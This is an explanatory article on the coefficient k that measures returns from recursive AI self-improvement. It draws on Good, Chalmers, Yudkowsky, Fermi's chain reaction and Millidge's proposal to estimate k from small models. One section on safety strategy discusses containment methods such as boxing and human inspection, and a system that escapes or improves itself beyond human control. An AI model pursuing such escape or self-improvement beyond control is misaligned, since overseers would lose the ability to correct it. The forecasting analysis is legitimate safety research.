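# The returns-on-intelligence coefficient k: estimating recursive self-improvement from smaller AI models

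## The chain-reaction model and what k measures

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce more capable AI systems, which then help to produce the next, with or without humans in the loop. The idea matters mainly for forecasting whether progress will speed up or die out. A simple model reduces the difference to a single number, k, the returns-on-intelligence coefficient, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces when it goes back into improving the system. If k is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and capabilities could rise much faster than human researchers alone could raise them. If k is below 1, the improvements shrink until the process stops.

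Writers use the term recursive self-improvement in incompatible ways. In a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, found that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. METR stopped using the term for technical purposes and asked how strong the feedback is. k is meant to measure that strength.

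### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

The argument behind the model comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually cited as 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

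This reasoning suggests that a machine slightly better than its designers may well design something better than itself, but it doesn't establish how much better. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the argument's most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He noted that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%, so there would be no explosion even though every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good supposed.

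Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, although he found proportionality plausible on an intuitive measure of intelligence. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he stated the proportionality thesis more compactly: within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Replacing the second δ with kδ turns the thesis into a question about the value of k. In the 10%, 5%, 2.5% example, k is 0.5.

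### The chain reaction written out

The comparison with a nuclear pile is older than Good's essay. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, likened an idea put into a mind to a neutron entering a pile from outside. The disturbance dies away in a pile below critical size but keeps growing in a large enough one, and Turing asked whether minds and machines show anything similar. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split further atoms, and others escape or go to waste. The effective neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described k as a return on investment for neutrons and asked what the corresponding return is on the cognitive work an AI does to give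 itself better algorithms or faster hardware.

In a footnote to the passage, he pointed out that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he intended no argument by analogy. He used the pile as a simple process to start from on the way to a more complicated one. He also noted that a heap of uranium does not try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI that pursues a goal may look for ways around an obstacle. For that reason he expected the eventual theory to look more like economics than physics.

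The algebra is short. Suppose a first improvement of size 1, from whatever source. It makes the system better at improving itself and so yields a second improvement of size k. The second yields a third of size k², and so on. Counting the first improvement as round one, the total after n rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k), for any k other than 1.

When k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.8, the successive gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, and the total never passes 5. With k = 1, every round adds the same amount, so the total after 20 rounds is 20 and its graph is a straight line. With k = 1.2, each gain is a fifth larger than the last, so growth is exponential. The twentieth gain is about 32, and the total by then is about 187.

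| k | Total after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 2,610 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 187 | about 414 million |

The rows for 0.95 and 1.05 show why k is hard to estimate near 1. After five rounds they differ by a single unit, which a noisy measurement could easily hide, but after a hundred rounds they differ by a factor of more than 130. Even below the threshold, a small error in k can greatly change the predicted total, because 1/(1 − k) is 20 at k = 0.95 and 100 at k = 0.99.

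### The Chicago pile and the delay per round

The formula counts rounds but does not include how long each one takes. The first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, shows how much this matters. The figures that follow are Yudkowsky's. The pile was a stack of uranium and graphite bricks, and each added layer raised k because a neutron had more chances to strike uranium before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57, so his team inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to hold the reaction down.

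They then drew one rod out in six-inch steps. At each step the neutron level rose and levelled off, as the formula predicts for a pile below the threshold. Such a pile multiplies a steady trickle of stray neutrons by 1/(1 − k), so the level settles higher each time k rises. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

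For that pile, k was only 1.0006. The experiment was safe mostly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are delayed, meaning they come from the later breakdown of fission products. The other 99.4%, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the fast reaction alone would have died out, and the full reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

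At k = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either case. If doubling takes a tenth of a second, each round lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas if it takes two minutes, rounds last about a tenth of a second on average, some 1,200 times longer. The real pile doubled about fourteen times in 28 minutes. At the same k, the hypothetical one would have doubled that many times in 1.4 seconds.

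A forecast in calendar time needs both k and the delay per round, which are separate quantities. An AI system that improves by rewriting its own software may complete a round in hours, while one that needs a new generation of chips has to wait for a factory. If k exceeds 1 only when the slow gains are included, growth proceeds at roughly the pace of those gains. The delay may also change between rounds. Chalmers considered machines that double in speed with every generation, so that the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so in theory an infinite number of rounds fits into a finite time even if the gain per round never grows, though he noted that physics would cut the process short.

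Fermi's confidence on the day rested on earlier measurements. The American government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that physicists had studied the pile's lattices, its repeating arrangements of uranium and graphite, in separate "exponential experiments" on smaller assemblies. They found a multiplication factor of 1.07 for the metal lattice at the centre and 1.04 for one of the others. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Fermi used measurements from the partly built pile to predict, days ahead and almost to the brick, the point at which the reaction would sustain itself. The lattice figures are well above 1.0006 because they describe the material as if it had no edges, whereas a finite pile loses neutrons through its surface and to its control rods. The physicists had a theory of those losses,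 so they could get from one number to the other. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* (ML is machine learning), expresses the hope that AI researchers could do something similar by estimating k in small, harmless models. Yudkowsky had been less hopeful about precision. He wrote that nobody understood the space of cognitive algorithms as Fermi understood neutrons, and that the most one could expect was a rough answer about whether the process can go critical at all.

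### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky illustrated the possibilities with three scenarios, each with an argument that a reasonable person might give for it.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. The argument is that most search problems grow exponentially, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only about log(w). Reinvesting the result gives log(w + log(w)), and the sequence converges very quickly. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first value is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later ones still round to 6.915. Yudkowsky illustrated this scenario with an imagined world where engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, a million such AIs accomplish little more than one, and building them does not repay the cost.

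In an "intelligence combustion," k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with intelligent people reinvesting what they discover, and on this view moving from human to artificial intelligence would not fundamentally change that process. Each AI would contribute only a small part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson but warned that Hanson had not confirmed it. Combustion could still be fast, since Hanson has predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year.

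In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delay is short. An AI reinvests its gains at once, by improving its own code or acquiring more servers, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky expects this outcome, largely because of evidence from human evolution. He cautions that the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several independent dimensions into one.

The middle term, combustion, has since changed its meaning. Yudkowsky used it for exponential growth, but *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* uses it for the case where returns are exactly 1 and intelligence grows linearly. The post treats sustained returns of exactly 1 as vanishingly unlikely, although the average might be 1 over some range. By the algebra above, the post is right that growth is linear at k = 1, and Yudkowsky's exponential case has k slightly above 1.

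The same curve can count as critical or supercritical depending on the unit. If an economy grows by 3% a year, each year's gain in dollars is 1.03 times the previous year's, so k is 1.03 and growth is exponential. In percentage points, the gain is 3 every year, so k is 1 and growth is linear.

### The missing unit

Neutrons are identical and a detector can count them, so "twice as many" has a clear meaning, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He replied that only measures close to the intuitive notion of intelligence are of interest. That excludes perverse scales, but it does not settle whether to use, say, a test score or its logarithm, and the value of k can depend on that choice.

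The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* says that any such growth claim must first name a quantity, then claim that it will accelerate. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to reach outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, across many fields and using little computation. He conceded that this definition might not suit the problem and that it might be wiser to reason about quantities closer to what people can observe.

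Chalmers proposed a way to avoid relying on the concept of intelligence. He picks a specific capacity G, such as programming ability, and compares each system's G with the highest G that it can build into a successor. If systems with more G can always build successors that are better in at least the same proportion, G amplifies itself. If each generation has at least 1.1 times the G of its maker, G increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. This approach is cleaner, but people worry about what AI systems could do in science or in war, and runaway growth in programming ability increases those capacities only if they correlate with it. Chalmers called the strength of such correlations a substantive open question.

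### When k is not constant

The algebra also assumes that k stays the same from round to round, which is unlikely. According to a footnote in the 2022 post, k depends on the level of intelligence already reached, the environment and the goal. In noughts and crosses, more intelligence doesn't help once a player has learned never to lose, so the return is zero. An easily satisfied goal also makes the return zero. The post sets environment and goal aside by assuming a world as complex as the real one and an ambition large enough that more intelligence always helps. It also assumes that there is a highest useful level of intelligence, however remote, so k must eventually fall below 1. The range relevant to the post is narrow, from near-human to slightly superhuman ability over the next twenty years or so.

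If k changes between rounds, an early measurement can be badly misleading. If k starts at 1.2, as in the earlier example, and falls by 0.05 each round, the gains grow at first, level out in the fifth round and then shrink, and the total comes to about 15. A forecast based on the initial measurement, with k fixed at 1.2, would have been 187 after twenty rounds.

k could instead be close to zero in weak systems and large in strong ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. It can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler, but the faster compiler produces the same output from the same source, so the gains end after one round. Similarly, mice would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice. If AI is like this, human researchers must supply all the progress until a system can do competitive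 computer science itself, and k could be nearly zero before that point and above 1 after it. Yudkowsky guessed that the transition lies somewhere in the very wide interval between an improved compiler and a fast von Neumann running in many parallel copies.

### Scaling laws and elasticities

Two tools from outside the fission model help to tie k to data. The first is the scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, record the error of each (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next piece of text) and fit a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, in which the error is proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent were −0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the error by 11%, and halving the error would take about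 a million times as much computing power. A scaling law covers only the part of the feedback loop from resources to performance. Calculating k also requires knowing how much a model with lower error helps people obtain more resources or find better algorithms.

An elasticity, the second tool, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. In a power law, the exponent is the elasticity, so the error in the example above has an elasticity of −0.05 with respect to computing power. An elasticity compares percentages, so it is the same in dollars as in euros, and economists can multiply elasticities along the whole loop to get their own version of the threshold. This does not fully solve the problem with units, because replacing a capability score with its logarithm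 still changes the elasticity. METR's researchers think the most uncertain link in the loop is how much an increase in a model's capabilities would raise the rate of algorithmic progress.

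## The proposal to measure k in small models

The proposal to estimate k from existing AI models comes from *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, published on 30 December 2022. LessWrong (2022) lists the author as beren, whose profile links to the personal blog of Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher. Millidge wrote the post to start a joint analysis. He reviewed the kinds of research that seemed relevant to k, gave his interpretation of each, and asked readers for papers he had missed.

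### Why k matters for safety strategy

Millidge cared about k because it affects which safety methods are worth pursuing for an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. Developers might run such a system in an isolated environment ("boxing"), penalise it for large side effects, train it to pursue only short-term goals, or have people inspect its behaviour and internal workings. If a system slightly more capable than people can quickly make itself far more capable, none of these methods will control it for long. Researchers would then need a complete solution before anyone built the first AGI, because they could not learn from a failure.

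If self-improvement is slow and difficult, the same methods might contain early systems. AGIs would join the economy and gain power gradually, and researchers could find failures by experiment and correct them. Millidge also described a world where self-improvement is strong but containment works for a while. Researchers could run a few experiments in that world, but they would still have to solve the hard version of the problem before a system escapes or a careless group builds its own.

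Measuring k could not fully separate these cases, because strong self-improvement has the same k whether or not the containment holds. The delay per round also matters, since people would have time to react to a system with k above 1 if each round took a year. But a reliable estimate of k below 1 would make it much less likely that the first AGI could suddenly improve itself beyond human control, a possibility that would make most of the listed methods pointless.

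Millidge thought that Yudkowsky had only indirect evidence when he tried to put bounds on k in 2013. Almost all of it came from human evolution or from general facts about algorithms, because modern machine learning was still at an early stage. Evolution produced humans by a process very unlike the training of a neural network, so anyone who uses it as evidence about AI has to argue that the two are similar in the relevant way. By the end of 2022, researchers had trained many models of known size on known amounts of data and recorded how well each performed. Millidge hoped to use these results to build a more direct model of AGI, assuming developers could build AGI with the techniques of the time.

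### From scaling laws to a prediction

The argument starts with growth through scaling alone, where a system improves only because it gets more computing power and data. The scaling laws published by then, including the two Millidge named, Kaplan and Chinchilla, were all strongly sublinear power laws, meaning that performance rises much more slowly than the resources used. Millidge took this to imply that k is below 1 and concluded that scaling existing models alone was unlikely to produce a rapid takeoff.

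The exponents of these laws appeared to stay almost constant across orders of magnitude, which is why developers can predict a large model's error fairly accurately from small ones. He reasoned that if that continues, k is probably about constant around human level too, so a sudden acceleration just above that level would be unlikely, though not impossible.

In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Millidge later attributed this regularity mainly to the data, provided that the model's design is flexible enough to learn it. A large body of text contains a few patterns that account for most of its variation and a very long tail of lesser ones, whose importance falls off as a power law. A network learns the most important patterns fastest. On this account, a model ten times larger learns about ten times as many patterns, but the additional ones matter less and so reduce the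 error less. Millidge called himself "pretty uncertain" about the theory. If it is right, there is no reason for the curve to bend when a model reaches human ability, because the statistics of the text do not change at that point. But a steady exponent would then reflect those statistics, and would be little help in estimating how much faster AI research would go if the researchers, human or artificial, became more capable.

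Some forms of self-improvement are more direct than scaling, because the model works on its own training data or code. The last step in the 2022 argument is that if these forms turn out to be as regular as the scaling laws, researchers could estimate k in small models that pose no danger and use the result to predict how far a near-term AGI could improve itself.

Millidge acknowledged that he had little evidence that the condition holds. One direct form of self-improvement is self-training. A language model produces enhanced answers, for example by reasoning step by step or criticising its own drafts, and developers then fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the results. *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list that another LessWrong user posted the same day, includes several examples from 2022. In one, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois sampled a model's outputs,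 used a majority vote to decide which to keep, and fine-tuned the model on those. Developers can repeat this cycle, but Millidge knew of no work that had measured the gain from each round. He guessed, with 65% confidence, that the returns generally diminish, but added that there might be clever ways around this.

He knew even less about algorithmic self-improvement, in which AI systems design better learning methods. Researchers had tried to automate the search for network architectures and optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, but no automatically designed method was in wide use. Because models were becoming good at programming, he thought researchers should work out the scaling laws for this kind of self-improvement as soon as possible.

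Another of his reservations concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Nearly all known scaling laws described language models that predict text, and none covered systems that learn by playing against themselves or that plan with a model of the world. DeepMind and OpenAI had both started with reinforcement learning but seemed to have stopped scaling it in favour of language models. Millidge read this as weak evidence that reinforcement learning scales worse, and invited correction from anyone who knew the companies' reasons. That evidence is now weaker still, because the industry has returned to scaling reinforcement learning, as he noted in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). In that essay he also took a narrower view of scaling laws, writing that clear ones exist only for the relationship between a model's size, the amount of data it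 learns from (all drawn from one fixed distribution), and its error on text held back from training.

### A procedure for estimating k

The 2022 post does not describe an experiment. The steps below are a reconstruction of what its reasoning would require in practice.

1. Choose a feedback loop that a small model can complete. For example, the model writes solutions to programming problems, an automatic checker keeps the ones that work, and the experimenters fine-tune the model on them.
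2. Score the model, run one round and score it again. The difference is the gain. Continue for several rounds, with the same computing power and the same human effort in each.
3. Divide each gain by the one before it. The average of these ratios is the estimate of k for that model.
4. Repeat the whole experiment with models of several sizes and otherwise similar design.
5. Fit a curve to the values of k against model size.
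6. Extend the curve to the larger model of interest.

In an invented example, a model scores 50 points on a test, and three rounds of self-training raise its score by 4, then 3.2, then 2.56 points. Each gain after the first is 0.8 times the previous one, so k is 0.8 and the process is subcritical. If k stays the same, the gains will add up to 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points, and the model's score will level off at 70. The first three rounds account for almost half of the total gain.

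Suppose this model has 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and smaller versions with 1 billion and 100 million parameters gave k values of 0.78 and 0.76. k rises by 0.02 with every tenfold increase in size, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts a k of 0.84 for a model with a trillion parameters. If its first gain were also 4 points, that model would improve by 25 points in total.

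Real scores would be noisier, and the ratio of two differences is very sensitive to error. The score after the first round should be 54. If the test gives 54.5 by chance, the first gain becomes 4.5 and the second 2.7, and the first ratio drops to 0.6. If it gives 53.5, the gains become 3.5 and 3.7, and the ratio rises to 1.06, which makes a subcritical process look supercritical. Running more rounds would help only to a limited extent because the gains shrink. By the tenth round, the gain is only about half a point, no larger than the error. The experimenters would do better to repeat the early rounds many times from the same starting model and average the scores.

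### What the procedure assumes

Even with perfect measurements, the value of k extrapolated from small models is right only if a single scale captures capability, the self-improvement loop is the same at every size, no threshold lies between the small models and the large one, and outside inputs stay fixed.

A test score is a poor choice for the single scale. Gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as the model approaches it, so the measured k would eventually fall below 1 even if the system's abilities were growing explosively. A language model's prediction error has a much longer useful range, but it is only loosely related to the abilities that people care about. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, Millidge wrote that lower error generally improves performance on other tasks, but by an amount that is hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing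 data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the pattern.

By 2026 Millidge had an explanation for part of this. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a weak model that gets better at predicting ordinary web text also gets better at mathematics and programming, because the web contains some of both. As models grow, the two kinds of progress become less closely linked. Web text contains so little advanced mathematics that a model has to learn a vast number of other things, such as forum styles and celebrity gossip, before it makes much progress on new mathematical problems. He thought further scaling would still help there, but at an extremely low rate. An accurate estimate of k in terms of prediction error could therefore still be a bad guide to a model's ability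 to do AI research.

The requirement that the loop stay the same is hard to meet because small models can complete only the simpler loops. A small model can learn from its own answers but probably cannot write a better training algorithm, whereas a large one might do both. The returns from separate loops add up. If one point of improvement brings back 0.84 points through self-training and another 0.2 through better training code, k is 1.04, and the two loops together sustain growth even though either alone would die out. Even careful experiments on self-training in small models could not reveal the second loop's contribution.

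Millidge also acknowledged that scaling might carry a model past a capability threshold where a more powerful form of self-improvement becomes possible. A LessWrong essay, *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, describes an S-curve relating the intelligence that goes into the process to the intelligence that comes out. At the bottom, AI systems are too weak to help much, and at the top, further improvements are very hard to find. In between, the process is supercritical. On that view, small models could give a k close to zero and still lie just below the steep part of the curve. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Friction would build up as developers added computing power and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on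 their own), with more and more of the effort going into repetition. Neither essay reports measurements of k, but if either is right, extrapolating from a few small models could wrongly predict whether k is above or below 1 in larger ones.

Outside inputs can distort the estimate even within a single model. Suppose that in the invented case the experimenters fixed a fault in the checker after the first round, and that the repair added 1 of the 3.2 points gained in the second. The model's own contribution would be 2.2 points, and its ratio to the first gain would be 0.55 instead of 0.8. Small experiments can avoid this distortion by changing nothing between rounds. Avoiding it is much harder in commercial AI development, where each generation of models gets more chips, more staff and more human-made data. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Millidge described a huge industry that pays people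 to prove theorems, write code or do research so that AI companies can train the next models on the results.

### The missing half of the loop

The four assumptions all concern the final step of the argument, from small models to large ones. The argument also has a problem at the beginning, where Millidge inferred from the sublinear shape of the scaling laws that k is below 1, without accounting for the effect of capability on resources.

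Elasticities make the gap precise. Take the inverse of a model's error as its capability, so that halving the error counts as doubling the capability. With the earlier illustrative exponent of −0.05, the elasticity of capability with respect to computing power is 0.05. The other quantity in the loop is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who doubles the number of chips, or who finds a way to reach the same capability with half the training, has twice as much effective compute as before. Write b for the elasticity of effective compute with respect to capability. For small changes, multiplying the two links gives the return on one trip around the loop:

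k = 0.05 × b

If b is 10, k is 0.5. A 10% rise in effective compute makes the model 0.5% more capable, which raises effective compute by another 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If b is 30, k is 1.5. The same 10% rise leads to a further 15%, then 22.5%, and the growth compounds. If b is 20, k is exactly 1. The scaling law is the same in each case, so a sublinear curve does not by itself show that k is below 1.

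Millidge partly conceded the point. In the "Scaling with compute and data" section of the 2022 post, just after inferring that k is below 1, he wrote that the main uncertainty was how strongly lower error correlates with a greater ability to obtain computing power. He added that if this relationship is weaker than a power law, k is below 1. This is correct in the long run when, for instance, effective compute grows only with the logarithm of capability, because b then falls towards zero. But if the relationship is a power law, whether k is below 1 depends on the size of the exponent, which the post does not estimate.

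Whether a value of 20 is out of reach depends on the unit of capability. In the current unit, a model 1% more capable would have to bring in about 22% more effective compute, after compounding. But if someone measures capability as the inverse of the error raised to the twentieth power, capability rises in direct proportion to computing power, and b only has to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The change of unit doesn't affect the model, its usefulness or the product of the two elasticities. The exponent of a scaling law therefore puts no limit on k until someone has measured the other link in the same unit.

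That other link could work in several ways. A better model can earn money to buy more chips, or help researchers find more efficient algorithms. It can also improve the training data, which Millidge now treats as one of the main sources of progress. He argued in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that data closer to the desired skills lets a much smaller model learn them, and that this largely explains why some tiny models are far more capable than huge ones from a few years ago. AI companies already use models to generate examples of rare skills to train the next generation. If such examples let a developer reach the same skill in mathematics with a tenth of the training, effective compute for mathematics has risen tenfold without new chips. A scaling law fitted to one fixed body of text would not reflect that change.

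## The case for high returns, and against reading k from past curves

Millidge's argument depends on extending a curve from small models to large ones. Nine years earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had argued that past growth curves are poor guides to what a self-improving AI would do. People made all recorded technological progress with brains they could not enlarge, speed up or redesign. They reinvested the gains in more farms, laboratories and computers, but never in better brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence, so he expected it to progress far faster than the human curves suggest.

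### Why a steady curve can break

The argument is a version of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed let prices rise faster to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect more inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

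Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by his figure every 18 months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated the curve to a $1,000 computer with a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why the pace would stay the same once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that machine superintelligence would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because the doubling time depends on how hard chips are to improve and how fast engineers think. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through the period from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, so they would be unlikely to still need 18 months to design the next chip.

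If the researchers' speed doubled along with the chips, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as with Chalmers's machines, and the series would end after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe that figure, only that the curve would bend upward.

Hanson preferred the "outside view", forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the current one. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each trip. Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster mode of growth. He also warned that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that forecasters should check that they work where data are plentiful before applying them to the distant future.

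Yudkowsky replied that the method works for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, but people forecasting AI choose different comparison cases and get different answers. That is a fair objection to Hanson's forecast. Hanson's warning also applies to Yudkowsky, though, because nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the "optimisation power" of an engineer, and a theory with enough unmeasured quantities can fit almost any history.

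### What human evolution implies

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that human evolution did not slow down. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He admitted that the species names do not mark equal steps, but he thought brain sizes, tools and campfires showed steady or slightly accelerating progress. Fossils studied since show no obvious slowdown either. Weber (2023) compared the skull capacities of 193 hominins from the last seven million years with the archaeological record, and found that brain size and culture rose together from about two million years ago, with several leaps. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better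 brains.

Selection for intelligence may also have intensified as hominids came to compete more through intelligence. The later interval would then contain more selection than its length suggests, so returns could have diminished somewhat. Yudkowsky used population genetics to limit how far they could have diminished. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, it has a 0.6% chance and needs about 8,750 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, evolution would have stalled.

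The formula concerns reproductive success, however, not intelligence. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in cleverness can bring many more offspring. Yudkowsky conceded that this may have happened to some degree, and that such gains would not help an AI working on a scientific problem.

Even if the returns were linear, evolution by itself gives no value of k, because *Homo erectus* did not design the mutations that improved its descendants' brains. Yudkowsky gets from evolution to self-improvement by "folding in" the curve, which means he keeps the difficulty of each improvement the same but lets the mind's own ability set the pace of the work. In a simple version of this step, let W be all the work done so far on improving a mind, and I the intelligence that results. Outside effort adds to W at a constant rate, whereas a self-improving mind adds to it at a rate equal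 to I.

| Return on accumulated work | Growth of I with constant outside effort | Growth of I when the mind does the work |
|---|---|---|
| I = W | linear | exponential |
| I = √W | square root of time | linear |
| I = log W | logarithmic | roughly logarithmic |

Only the first row compounds. The result also depends on the assumption that a mind with twice the intelligence does twice the work, which fossils can't test. If the pace of work rose steeply enough with I, even logarithmic returns could lead to an explosion. Yudkowsky expected most systems either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with only a narrow range improving steadily.

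Brain size gave him a second argument. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Hominid brains grew even though a more efficient brain could have done the same work with less tissue, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. He inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. In AI, extra computing power might likewise raise the return on every other improvement and so lift k from below 1 to above 1 with no change to the program. He saw very little way to quantify that possibility, which is a problem for anyone who measures k only on small amounts of hardware.

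### Gains that happen once

Comparing humans with chimpanzees may exaggerate the returns on a better brain. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but there are also far more humans, and they pass on what they learn. If most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold into language, it was a large first gain that cannot recur, and we can learn little from it about the ratio between one gain and the next, which is what k measures.

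Yudkowsky accepted that hominids had crossed such thresholds, but he doubted that so young a species had crossed all of them. He also doubted that humans were already 99% of the way over the threshold of communication, since AIs might copy entire skills from one to another. Gabora and Smith (2018) offer some support for more than one threshold. They trace open-ended human culture to two cognitive transitions, the earlier of which was a finer-grained memory more than two million years ago. Still, going from no shared knowledge to a little could be worth more than all later improvements in sharing it. Yudkowsky raised this possibility too, but offered the printing press as a counterexample because it seemed to bring larger returns than writing or speech had.

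In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy with evolution altogether. He disputes that AI training will produce an inner process that gains abilities much faster than training does, as human culture did compared with natural selection. One reason for doubt is that genes could not carry what an animal learned in its lifetime, so almost all of it was lost when the animal died. Culture prevented that loss, and AI training may have no comparable loss left to prevent. But this does not explain why many other animals learn from their parents without building civilisations. Until someone explains why humans were different, human history is weak evidence for either a high or a low k.

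### Chess, speed and numbers

Computer chess supplies evidence for both sides, depending on how playing strength is measured. For a fixed program, exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in Elo, the standard chess rating. That looks like a falling k, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 points to odds of 100 to 1. If each doubling of computing power added 60 points, it would multiply the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.4, so the odds would grow roughly as the square root of computing power.

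Better software improved chess programs more than better hardware did. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and, by Yudkowsky's figures, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed. An AI that could find such improvements would not have to wait for new chips, so it could have both a higher k and a shorter delay per round. But people wrote Rybka, and a chess program cannot write a better one however well it plays, so its own k is zero.

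Faster thinking mainly affects the delay. Many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so Intel cannot bring out new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that the researchers' thinking limits their progress. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking faster would only leave them waiting longer. He compared slow instruments to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. As a teenager he had expected faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more.

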